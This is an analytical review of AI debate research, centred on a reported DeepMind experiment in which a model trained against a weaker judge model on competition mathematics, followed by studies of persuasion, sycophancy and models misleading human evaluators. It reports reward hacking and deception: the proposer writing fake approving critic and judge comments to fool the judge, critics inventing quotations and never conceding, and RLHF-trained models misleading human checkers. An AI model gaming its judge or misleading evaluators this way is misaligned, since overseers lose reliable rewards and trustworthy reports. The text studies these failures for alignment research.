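In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment with a better outcome than that of Wells and colleagues, whose critics learned to make the judge reject correct solutions. A model trained against a judge alone soon learned to exploit it, and the model's answers got worse. When the model also faced a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the answers stayed good. But this worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. The model also learned more slowly with a critic, which may explain part of the result.

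### One model in two roles

The experiment trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model. It played both proposer and critic, with the same parameters but a different prompt for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. The questions were competition mathematics problems similar to those in AIME. Half were used for training and the other half for validation, which tested the model on problems it had not trained on.

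The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The experiment therefore imitates a situation the researchers expect to be common, in which an older model supervises the training of a newer and better one.

Each training debate works as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
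2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If a share $r$ of the votes favours the proposer, the proposer's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$.

In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critique before the judge votes, and the reply also earns $r$. Critiques and replies have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and going over it brings a penalty that grows with the excess. Solutions and private reasoning have no word limit.

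Each training example updates the model on a single turn of the debate, picked at random. The program generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and uses the rewards for the update. About half of the examples therefore train the model to write solutions in an ordinary debate, and a third do when the debate includes a reply.

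Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training a proposer alone. In the baseline, the judge votes on the solution without a critique. In answer-key training, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The answer-key run shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect rewards.

In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they would keep only the proposer's first answer when people use the model, as in the 2018 proposal. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie, as long as the pressure improves the first answers.

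### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To find out whether the judge was still doing its job, the researchers compared its verdicts with the answer key throughout training. They summarised the comparison with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+b)(c+d)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth. It is +1 if every verdict is correct and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

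These invented figures show one judge's verdicts on 100 solutions from each of two proposers:

| | Proposer right 70% of the time | Proposer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 | 81 |
| Right answers rejected | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 18 | 6 |
| **Judge accuracy** | 81% | 87% |
| **MCC** | 0.53 | 0.42 |

For the first proposer, the top of the fraction is 63 × 18 − 7 × 12 = 1,050. The bottom is the square root of 75 × 70 × 30 × 25, or about 1,984, so the fraction is about 0.53.

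The formula gives zero divided by zero for a judge who accepts everything. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that 0 is the sensible value here. A judge who tosses a coin would also score 0 on average.

The table also shows a weakness of the measure. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in both columns, yet the coefficient is lower for the better proposer. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, acknowledge that the coefficient depends on the share of right answers and therefore describes a judge's performance on one particular set of cases. This matters little in the DeepMind experiment, because accuracy stayed between about 65% and 75%. With the error rates in the example, raising accuracy from 65% to 75%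 would lower the coefficient only from 0.53 to 0.52.

A second complication, which is harder to rule out, is that the coefficient could fall during training without the proposer exploiting anything, even though Kenton and colleagues define such a decline as reward hacking. As a proposer improves, it stops making the easiest mistakes, and the remaining ones may be hard for any judge to spot. A falling coefficient is stronger evidence of reward hacking when the proposer's reward rises while its answers get worse, as happened in the baseline.

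### Two points higher, and for longer

The table gives the highest validation accuracy that each method reached.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Debate's peak was 2.1 points above the baseline's, and the answer key's was 4.7 points above it. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap:

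$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

Training with the weak judge alone produced a baseline model that, at its peak, was about six points better at the problems than the judge. Adding the critic increased that lead by two points.

The 45% is a rough figure, partly because there was only one answer-key run. The 95% interval for that run is about 75.9% to 78.7%, so even if the other two numbers were exact, debate could have recovered between a third and two thirds of the gap.

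Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's. They say this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. If the true uncertainty were twice as large, the probability would be about 93%.

Google DeepMind's way of choosing each run's peak may also favour debate. It picked the moment with the highest measured accuracy and reported that same measurement, so luck inflates every peak a little. The published intervals imply about 3,200 answers at the peak of each baseline run but about 1,600 for each debate run, so debate's peaks are noisier, with a standard error of roughly one percentage point per run. Debate's accuracy also stayed near its maximum for longer, which gave more chances to pick a lucky moment. Measuring accuracy again on fresh questions at the chosen moments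 would remove this bias.

The researchers care more about what happened after the peak. Baseline accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward, which rises both while the baseline model is improving and while it is getting worse, so the developer can't tell from it when to stop. Stopping the baseline late significantly reduces accuracy, but with debate the timing matters much less.

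This is a good argument where checking answers is very expensive. A developer that can afford to have experts mark a few hundred answers from time to time could find the baseline's peak directly. Debate would then add about two points over that peak, and would require more training steps to do so.

Two players who improve at the same speed can produce a steady win rate, so the researchers checked for learning by having proposers play critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later proposers won more often against the same critic during roughly the first 40% of training, while later critics did better against the same proposer only during about the first 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and there was no sign of the players cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn.

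### What the proposer learned without a critic

The baseline model learned to add comments imitating the judge or an approving critic to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its parameters had not changed.

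In one example, a boss gives a secretary nine letters one at a time during the day, in order, placing each on top of the pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer correctly counted $2^7 = 128$ combinations of the first seven letters that could still be on the pile. It then assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, and the total is 704. After answering 128, the proposer wrote several paragraphs in which an imaginary critic and judge found nothing wrong. The real judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

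The prompt may have encouraged this kind of trick. The standard prompt for solutions says that an opponent called Bob will look for errors and that the proposer must convince a judge "to win the debate and be rewarded". If the baseline used it too, the prompt gave the model characters to imitate. With a plainer prompt, the model might have developed different tricks, or developed them more slowly.

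Tricks of this kind carry over easily to new questions. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training data, answer-key training produced a large gap between rewards on training questions and on new ones, because the model had learned solutions that did not generalise. With the judge alone, the gap widened only a little. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge is much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model that earns high rewards from a judge on new questions may therefore have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses rather than to do mathematics.

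### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out real gaps, which convinced the judge. The critic also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

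One good critique concerns a problem about three positive numbers, in which the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of a certain sum. The proposer found the smallest value that met a necessary condition and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic correctly replied, in about 80 words, that at this value the relevant cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem needs three. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is about 15.97. A judge could easily have missed such a small error in a solution that looked competent, but after reading the critique, the judge checked the point and rejected the answer.

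The researchers tried two prompts for the critic. The standard one describes the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty is to the truth, and instructs it to confirm that a correct solution is correct. The other instructs it to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Critics often conceded at the start of training but rarely did by the end, when they behaved the same way with either prompt.

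This happens because of how the critic is rewarded. If the proposer is right and would get all eight of the judge's votes, a critic that agrees earns nothing, while one whose quibble wins over a single vote earns 0.125. Training therefore teaches the critic to quibble more and concede less, and the prompt doesn't affect the reward. An instruction to be honest may change how the critic behaves at the start of training but not how it behaves by the end.

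### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every question. According to Kenton and colleagues, the accuracy of the proposer's answers then collapsed. This happened even though the judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

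The critic has the easier job because it sees the solution before it writes and can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. The team sees some merit in this, since a solution then has to be very convincing to earn a reward. But if the critic can win against any solution, the proposer earns no more reward for a correct solution than for an incorrect one.

Accuracy was similar in all the runs with limits of 50 to 150 words. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues say that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Their success is compatible with the failure that Wells and colleagues saw, because critics tried to bluff the judge in both experiments and the DeepMind team gave them less space to do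 it.

A critic may need more than the 150-word limit to explain a subtle error in a long argument, and if it can't explain the error, the judge may accept the solution. This probably matters less for competition problems with a single decisive mistake than it would for research or software.

It would also be useful to know how much a length limit could do without a critic. The baseline proposer had no such limit and wrote pages of imaginary approval. The closest test required the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. But limiting each step doesn't necessarily limit the whole solution, so a limit on total length is still worth trying.

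### A weaker judge and a reply from the proposer

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve problems by itself, so it had to rely more on the debate.

The weakened judge's verdicts were least stable with no critic and most stable when the proposer could also reply to the critique. Answer accuracy followed the same order. With a reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the ordinary judge without a reply. The reply did not help with the ordinary judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

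With the weakened judge and a reply, the coefficient started lower than with the ordinary judge and no reply, but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the speed of the decline may matter more than the coefficient's level. A mediocre but stable judge would then train a model better, though more slowly, than one that starts well but soon becomes exploitable.

The debates looked worse than the accuracy suggests. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. When the proposer could reply, it made accusations and used capital letters, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than when the proposer could not reply. In a calmer example, the critic vaguely told the judge to look carefully at a derivative, the proposer showed that the derivative was standard, and the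 judge accepted a correct answer.

These bluffs may be why rebuttals mattered here but not in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critics were untrained. A rebuttal is more useful once the critic has learned to make accusations that a short answer can disprove.

### Prompts to mislead

If training can override an instruction to be honest, it might also override one to deceive. To test this, the researchers told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a subtle, hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones.

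At first the proposer obeyed the instruction to be wrong, often clumsily. In one case it tried five possibilities for the smallest number whose successive roots, rounded down, are all different. None worked, but it answered 1,024 anyway. The seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2, and the judge rejected the answer. Some solutions mentioned the instruction itself.

Both with and without a critic, accuracy rose during training to about the same peak as with ordinary prompts. The baseline model took about a fifth of the training steps to learn to ignore the instruction. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem is an easier way to convince the judge than inventing a good false solution. The baseline model then began to exploit the judge as before, and debate again kept the verdicts more reliable.

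Training did not correct the critic in the same way. With the weakened judge, the critic instructed to mislead kept inventing errors, and the judge believed it. Training discourages this critic from defending wrong solutions, which loses it votes, but encourages it to attack right ones, which can win votes, just as it does for a critic with an honest prompt. The proposer's answers still improved to about the same level as with an ordinary critic, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

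The researchers call this a relatively mild test. The proposers were prompted to deceive, which differs from having become deceptive through earlier training, and they were bad at deception to begin with. Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported in September 2026 that when they told a model to underperform on one topic, its poor performance faded much more slowly on that topic than on others during debate training. The DeepMind team also notes that debate gives accurate rewards only if both players try to win. It hopes to start with models that are not inclined to collude and to use training to keep them that way.

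### A critic trained on the right answers

The critic's reward stopped rising quite early. It may have been unable to find more errors, or unable to convince the judge. To find out which, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key.

In one version, the critic earned a reward for saying correctly whether the solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new questions. In the other, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The critic's reward rose only slowly in this version.

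The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers but had difficulty convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from, but Kenton and colleagues did not find out which. The rewards in the two versions are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap between the critic's ability to recognise wrong answers and its ability to convince the judge of them.

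This result helps explain the ordinary critic's behaviour. If a critic rewarded for correct verdicts benefits only slowly from telling the judge the truth, a critic rewarded for every rejection has even more reason to look for wording that persuades the judge to reject. The result also suggests that a judge better at following a sound argument might improve debate more than a stronger critic would.

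### Other methods that failed

Among other ways of protecting the judge, the team tried showing it two solutions and asking for the better one, since a correct solution might expose the mistake in a wrong one. The model learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it had exploited single verdicts, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The test was preliminary and had no separate validation questions.

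Debates did no better than the baseline when the judge could declare a draw or when the critic did not train. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train together with the proposer. That would answer a question Wells and colleagues left open and conflict with Arcadia Alignment's selection tests, in which a stronger critic added little. A critic in training can respond to each new trick as the proposer develops it, which is impossible when selecting from a fixed pool of critiques. But Kenton and colleagues give no scores for the fixed critics and do not explain how closely the set-up matched the main runs, so their conclusion goes further than the published evidence supports.

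### Slower learning as another explanation

The strongest reason to doubt the main comparison is that the proposer trained more slowly in debate than in the baseline. To keep the two players stable, the researchers set debate's learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each debate batch trained the model to write solutions. By a crude count, each step of debate therefore gave the proposer an eighth as much training as a step of the baseline.

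A model that changes more slowly will also take longer to discover how to exploit a judge. In the baseline, imitating the judge became common by 30% of the way through training. If debate training were eight times slower, the run would have ended long before imitation became common, and its absence would be little evidence that the critic prevented it. This explanation is plausible because in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), restricting the direction of the updates was enough to delay reward hacking substantially, without a critic.

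The same concern applies to the weakened judge. With a reply, only a third of the examples trained the first solution, so the proposer learned most slowly in the version where the judge remained most reliable.

Slower learning cannot easily explain all of these results. If debate had only stretched the baseline's curve, accuracy should have peaked at the same level, but it peaked two points higher. Accuracy also levelled off after 40% of the debate run, whereas a stretched baseline curve would have started to decline soon after its peak. Matches between earlier and later players also suggest that both had mostly finished learning. Still, a lower learning rate alone can raise the peak, because smaller steps make it easier to settle on a good solution. Part of the two-point gain may also be luck.

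A baseline with the same learning rate and the same number of solutions per step would settle most of this if it ran long enough, but Kenton and colleagues do not report one. They could also compare the two methods at equal distances from the original model instead of after equal numbers of steps, as researchers who study reward hacking often do. If debate still had better answers and verdicts at the same distance, the improvement would be due to the critic. Without these comparisons, the evidence that a critic protects the judge is good but not conclusive, and the evidence on how much it does so is weak.

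### Final answers in mathematics

The mathematics problems and the training algorithm belong to Google, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. But the judge is publicly available, and a team with enough computing power could attempt a similar experiment with public problems. This would also help show whether the results depend on these two models, which have similar designs and training data. A person judging a far more capable AI might fail in quite different ways.

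The accuracy measure and the judge both assess only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct, as it does in answer-key training. This makes the judge's work harder in a debate, because the final answer may still be right even when a critic shows that a step is wrong. The judge then has to solve the problem itself, whereas debate is supposed to let it check only the disputed step. If any serious flaw made a solution count as wrong, a good critique would be more decisive and the proposer would have less to gain from shortcuts. But the researchers would then need some way to mark whole solutions, which is much more work than comparing numbers.

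Mathematics also suits debate because a critic can often prove an error. In open-ended research or advice, a judge may be unable to tell a sound objection from one that is only plausible. Kenton and colleagues want to use debate mainly for such tasks, and for parts of programming that tests don't cover, such as whether code is easy to maintain. For a first experiment, they suggest training smaller models and using a more powerful judge, which takes no part in the training, in place of the answer key. That could show whether debate protects a weak judge's verdicts outside mathematics, although a trick that fools both judges would look like an improvement.

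## What debate training does to persuading, conceding and misleading

The critics in the Google DeepMind experiment gradually stopped conceding, even when their prompt told them to be honest, because conceding earned them nothing. Debate training can therefore affect not only a model's accuracy but also how firmly it defends an answer, how readily it concedes, and whether it argues for claims it has reason to doubt. Whether these changes are improvements depends on who is right, since a model that never changes its answer resists good arguments as well as bad ones.

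### Stubborn and easily swayed

Even without debate training, language models can be both too stubborn and too easily swayed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the two tendencies separately in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and recorded how confident it was. A second prompt then gave Gemma the answer of a fictitious other model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The prompt also either showed Gemma its own first answer or hid it.

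Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, these rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing its first answer gave Gemma no new information, but raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. Gemma's reluctance to switch disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model.

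To find out whether Gemma also overreacted to disagreement, Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lost on average 2.6 times as much confidence as the rule prescribes. In this example, a loss that large would leave it below 40%, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the right effect.

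By the same rule, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above about 92%. Even with an adviser no better than a coin toss, the threshold was 77%. The adviser gave only an answer, without any arguments for it.

These results suggest that a model may defend a solution simply because the prompt labels it as the model's own. Shuffling the two solutions, as Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning does, should make the model less likely to automatically defend that solution or automatically concede to the other.

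Facing an opponent doesn't necessarily make models more realistic about their chances. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models took part in 60 policy debates and privately rated their chances of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so the two sides' ratings should add up to 100%, but the models were systematically overconfident.

### Susceptible listeners

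Debaters also give reasons for their answers. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on sarcasm, sentiment and commonsense questions, each with two possible answers. Two models first answered separately, ten times each. When they disagreed, one model, the listener, read the other's answer and explanation alongside its own and answered again. The influence score runs from 0 (the listener's answers stay the same) to 1 (it always switches).

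Most scores were above 0.5, and they depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Across models and tasks, the standard deviation was 0.19 for susceptibility and 0.10 for persuasiveness. A model that answered consistently could still be easy to persuade. For nearly every text, Gemma 3 27B gave the same sarcasm label in all ten attempts, but its susceptibility on that task was 0.89. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was much less consistent and had the lowest susceptibility, 0.28. Small models were often as persuasive as larger ones from the same family.

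The content of the explanations mattered too. In one test, Laustsen and colleagues swapped the labels, so that Llama 70B saw gpt-oss's answer and explanation labelled as its own, and its own labelled as the other model's. Llama's influence score fell from 0.58 to 0.43. When gpt-oss was the listener, the same swap raised its score from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss's reasoning, whichever model the prompt credited with it. The test covered only one pair of models on one task, but it suggests that a good enough argument can outweigh a model's preference for its own answer.

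A persuasive answer can still be wrong. Reading another model's answer mostly improved accuracy on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced it on sentiment, the easiest.

Group pressure can also sway a model. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted visual experiments from social psychology and found that models that scored almost perfectly alone became highly susceptible to influence in a group. Larger and unanimous groups had more influence. A debate among several copies of a model can produce this situation, with one correct copy facing a unanimous majority.

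### Training models to accept good corrections and resist bad ones

If susceptibility depends mainly on the listener, developers can try to train better listeners. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, call their method persuasion-balanced training. It builds a tree of possible conversations about each trivia question:

1. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer the question separately. If the second model saw the first answer, it would usually adopt it.
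2. The models then take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes one reply based on logic, one on emotion and one on its own credibility. The listener writes one reply with a prompt to resist and one with a prompt to accept. Every reply starts a new branch.
3. A branch ends when the models agree, or after four turns.
4. A reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies below it.
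5. Two replies to the same message that give different answers form a preference pair, and the one with more points is the preferred reply.

In symbols, the score of a reply $y$ is

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{replies to } y} s(y')$$

In one example, the right answer is Shirley Bassey, but one model has suggested Paul McCartney. A reply that insists on Bassey and leads to two more correct replies scores 3. A reply that only says "I disagree" can also be preferred if the conversation later reaches the right answer.

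Taken literally, the formula can favour the wrong reply because it adds up points instead of averaging them. A listener that accepts a correct answer ends the branch with one point. If it rejects the answer, its own reply earns nothing, but the persuader may then write three more correct replies, which count towards the listener's score.

The models first learn to imitate the preferred replies and then train with DPO, using the conversation so far as the prompt. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained one version only on pairs that reward resisting a wrong answer, another only on pairs that reward accepting a right one, and a third on an equal mixture, for which they had to discard some of the more common resistance pairs. The points come from an answer key, so no judge's opinion enters the training data.

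The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B in percent, averaged over three training runs. The first two columns come from new trivia conversations, in which another speaker argues against a right answer or corrects a wrong one. The misinformation column shows how often an adversary talked the model into a false belief, so lower is better. In the last test, the user replies to every answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

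| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 85.8 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 22.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

The model trained only to resist adopted the least misinformation, but it also rejected most valid corrections. In some runs it learned to refuse to answer, which explains its low accuracy before the challenge. It kept right answers no more often than the untrained model, although the same training improved the two smaller models on that measure. Balanced training did best in both directions. Averaged over three models, it raised accuracy on the trivia conversations from 48.9% to 63.9%.

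Balanced training hardly changed the large model's accuracy before the challenge, so it did not work by teaching the model more trivia. It made the smaller models less accurate before the challenge. Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 54.7%, though its accuracy after the challenge rose from 34.4% to 52.4%.

Training only to accept also reduced the damage from "Are you sure?" from 33.0 points to 9.5, which is surprising for a model trained to give way. Perhaps the model had nothing to accept, since the challenge doesn't include another answer, or perhaps any practice with disagreement helps. The same effect may explain some of the benefit of balanced training on this test.

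### Stronger and weaker teammates

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had the 70B model discuss trivia questions with the weaker Llama 8B. Without training, the pair scored 8.7 points lower when the 70B model went first. The model that goes first is also the first to read the other's answer and reconsider its own, so the 8B model got the first chance to change the 70B model's answer. Balanced training of the 70B model made the order matter much less and raised the average score over both orders from 71.7% to about 74%.

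On commonsense questions, which were not part of the training, the untrained team scored 78.5% in the better order and 73.2% in the worse one. With a trained 70B model, the scores were 78.5% and 77.7%. Training therefore reduced the gap between the two orders from 5.3 points to 0.8 without raising the best score.

To find out how a trained model decides whether to switch answers, the researchers tried to predict its choices. They could predict 95.9% of Llama 8B's choices from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Adding other information, such as how confident the speakers sounded, barely improved the predictions. The model seems to adopt whichever answer it finds more plausible. But those probabilities may already reflect the argument it has just read, and the analysis didn't include a measure of how good the arguments were, so it can't show whether a sound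 argument moves the model more than a bad one.

The training seems to have helped less with how the model argues. In 11 of the 20 team conversations the researchers read, the model relied on some kind of repetition, and it often added phrases such as "I am 100% confident".

### Rewards for being convincing

Without an answer key, a developer may have to reward a model for convincing someone, which might teach it to defend wrong answers better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict human ratings, and another model is trained to score well with it.

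Their experiment drew on debate research. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate answers and arguments from the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, and they trained one of their two reward models for story questions on human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected. But the model they were training argued alone, as a consultant does. They trained a separate model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

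Human evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to check a program. They approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often they approved the model's work on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
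|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

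The story results depend on a flawed set-up in which neither the model nor the reward model had enough of the story, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and then argued for it. They also found that the programming set-up cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, and that limit may itself have encouraged dense code.

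Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a longer version of the critique. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so their critique doesn't overturn the finding that evaluators became easier to fool. The original experiment shows that a model can learn to convince people when it has little chance of learning to be right. It is much weaker evidence about training in which the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

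Researchers can check the facts a model cites in political persuasion, even though the opinion at stake has no correct answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. They measured agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation with a model.

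Fine-tuning open models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations had no significant effect. Choosing their replies with a reward model that predicted changes of opinion increased their persuasive effect by 2.3 points. At each turn, the reward model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect grew from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Because this method, called best-of-N selection, only chooses among replies, the result doesn't show how reinforcement learning would have changed the replies the model itself generates.

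The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. But the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, cautions that false claims may not be more persuasive than true ones. A model that has to produce many factual claims may run out of reliable ones.

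The debaters at New York University also learned to supply more evidence, and software checked their quotations. The political conversations had no such check and no opponent to point out mistakes.

### What an opponent changes

Supporters of debate reply that an opponent makes misleading arguments less profitable. Suppose a false claim raises the judge's confidence by 20 points if nobody exposes it and lowers it by 30 points if the opponent does. If the chance of exposure is $e$, the claim pays only when

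$$20(1-e) > 30e$$

that is, when the chance of exposure is below 40%. A lone advocate faces no such risk. But neither does a debater who speaks last, and an opponent who can't find the error or can't explain it to the judge doesn't add much risk either.

Earlier experiments partly support this reply. In the tests by Khan and colleagues and the training at New York University, debaters became more useful to the judge as they became more persuasive, but consultants did not. Google DeepMind's proposer did not learn to fake approval when it had a critic, though slower training may partly explain this. But an opponent can also gain from using tricks. For example, the critics trained by Wells and colleagues learned to make unfounded accusations.

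The judges in all three training experiments were language models, so these results don't show whether an opponent would have prevented the effect that Wen and colleagues measured in people. Researchers could train the same model with and without an opponent, then ask people with limited time to check each version's answers when no opponent is present. If people approved fewer wrong answers from the version trained with an opponent, debate training would have changed how the model answers outside debates as well as its chances of winning them.

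Zero-sum rewards also give neither player a reason to concede. In persuasion-balanced training, conceding to a correct answer can be the preferred reply, but only because an answer key shows which answer is correct. Without a key, a debate would need a judge able to tell whether a player was right to concede.

### Habits outside the debate

Tests by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues give some evidence that habits learned in conversations between models carry over to conversations with users. After training on trivia disputes, their models were less likely to change their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and less likely to accept misinformation, even on other sets of questions. The model trained only to resist persuasion also carried over an unwanted habit of always disagreeing in team discussions. Many of its training examples were generated with a prompt that told it to disagree, but the test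 prompt did not.

All of these tests use questions with short factual answers, so they don't show how the models would respond to a user who wants an opinion on an essay or who rejects advice for personal reasons. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that resistance to persuasion could also make a model more "stubborn" and harder to control. They add that a model may say it agrees without having changed its position, and its words are the only evidence of a change.

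In adversarial debate, a model that plays both roles with the same parameters gets a lot of practice at attacking correct work. This habit might carry over to ordinary requests, or it might stay within the critic's role, since the model always practises it with a critic's prompt. Answer accuracy and judge accuracy can't settle which happens. A direct test would give the model the same ordinary requests before and after training, including correct work to review, and false claims and valid corrections from users. More objections to correct work would be a sign of needless contradiction, and more agreement with false claims a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test needs valid corrections because a model that rejects everything users say would otherwise appear free of sycophancy.

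## Telling better reasoning from a style of argument

Debate training gives a model practice in objecting, conceding and drawing conclusions, but the model can become fluent at all three without getting better at finding errors. It may then write "wait, the third step doesn't follow" whether or not the third step is wrong, and a reader who doesn't check the step will find the objection equally convincing either way.

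### Imitation that pleased the raters

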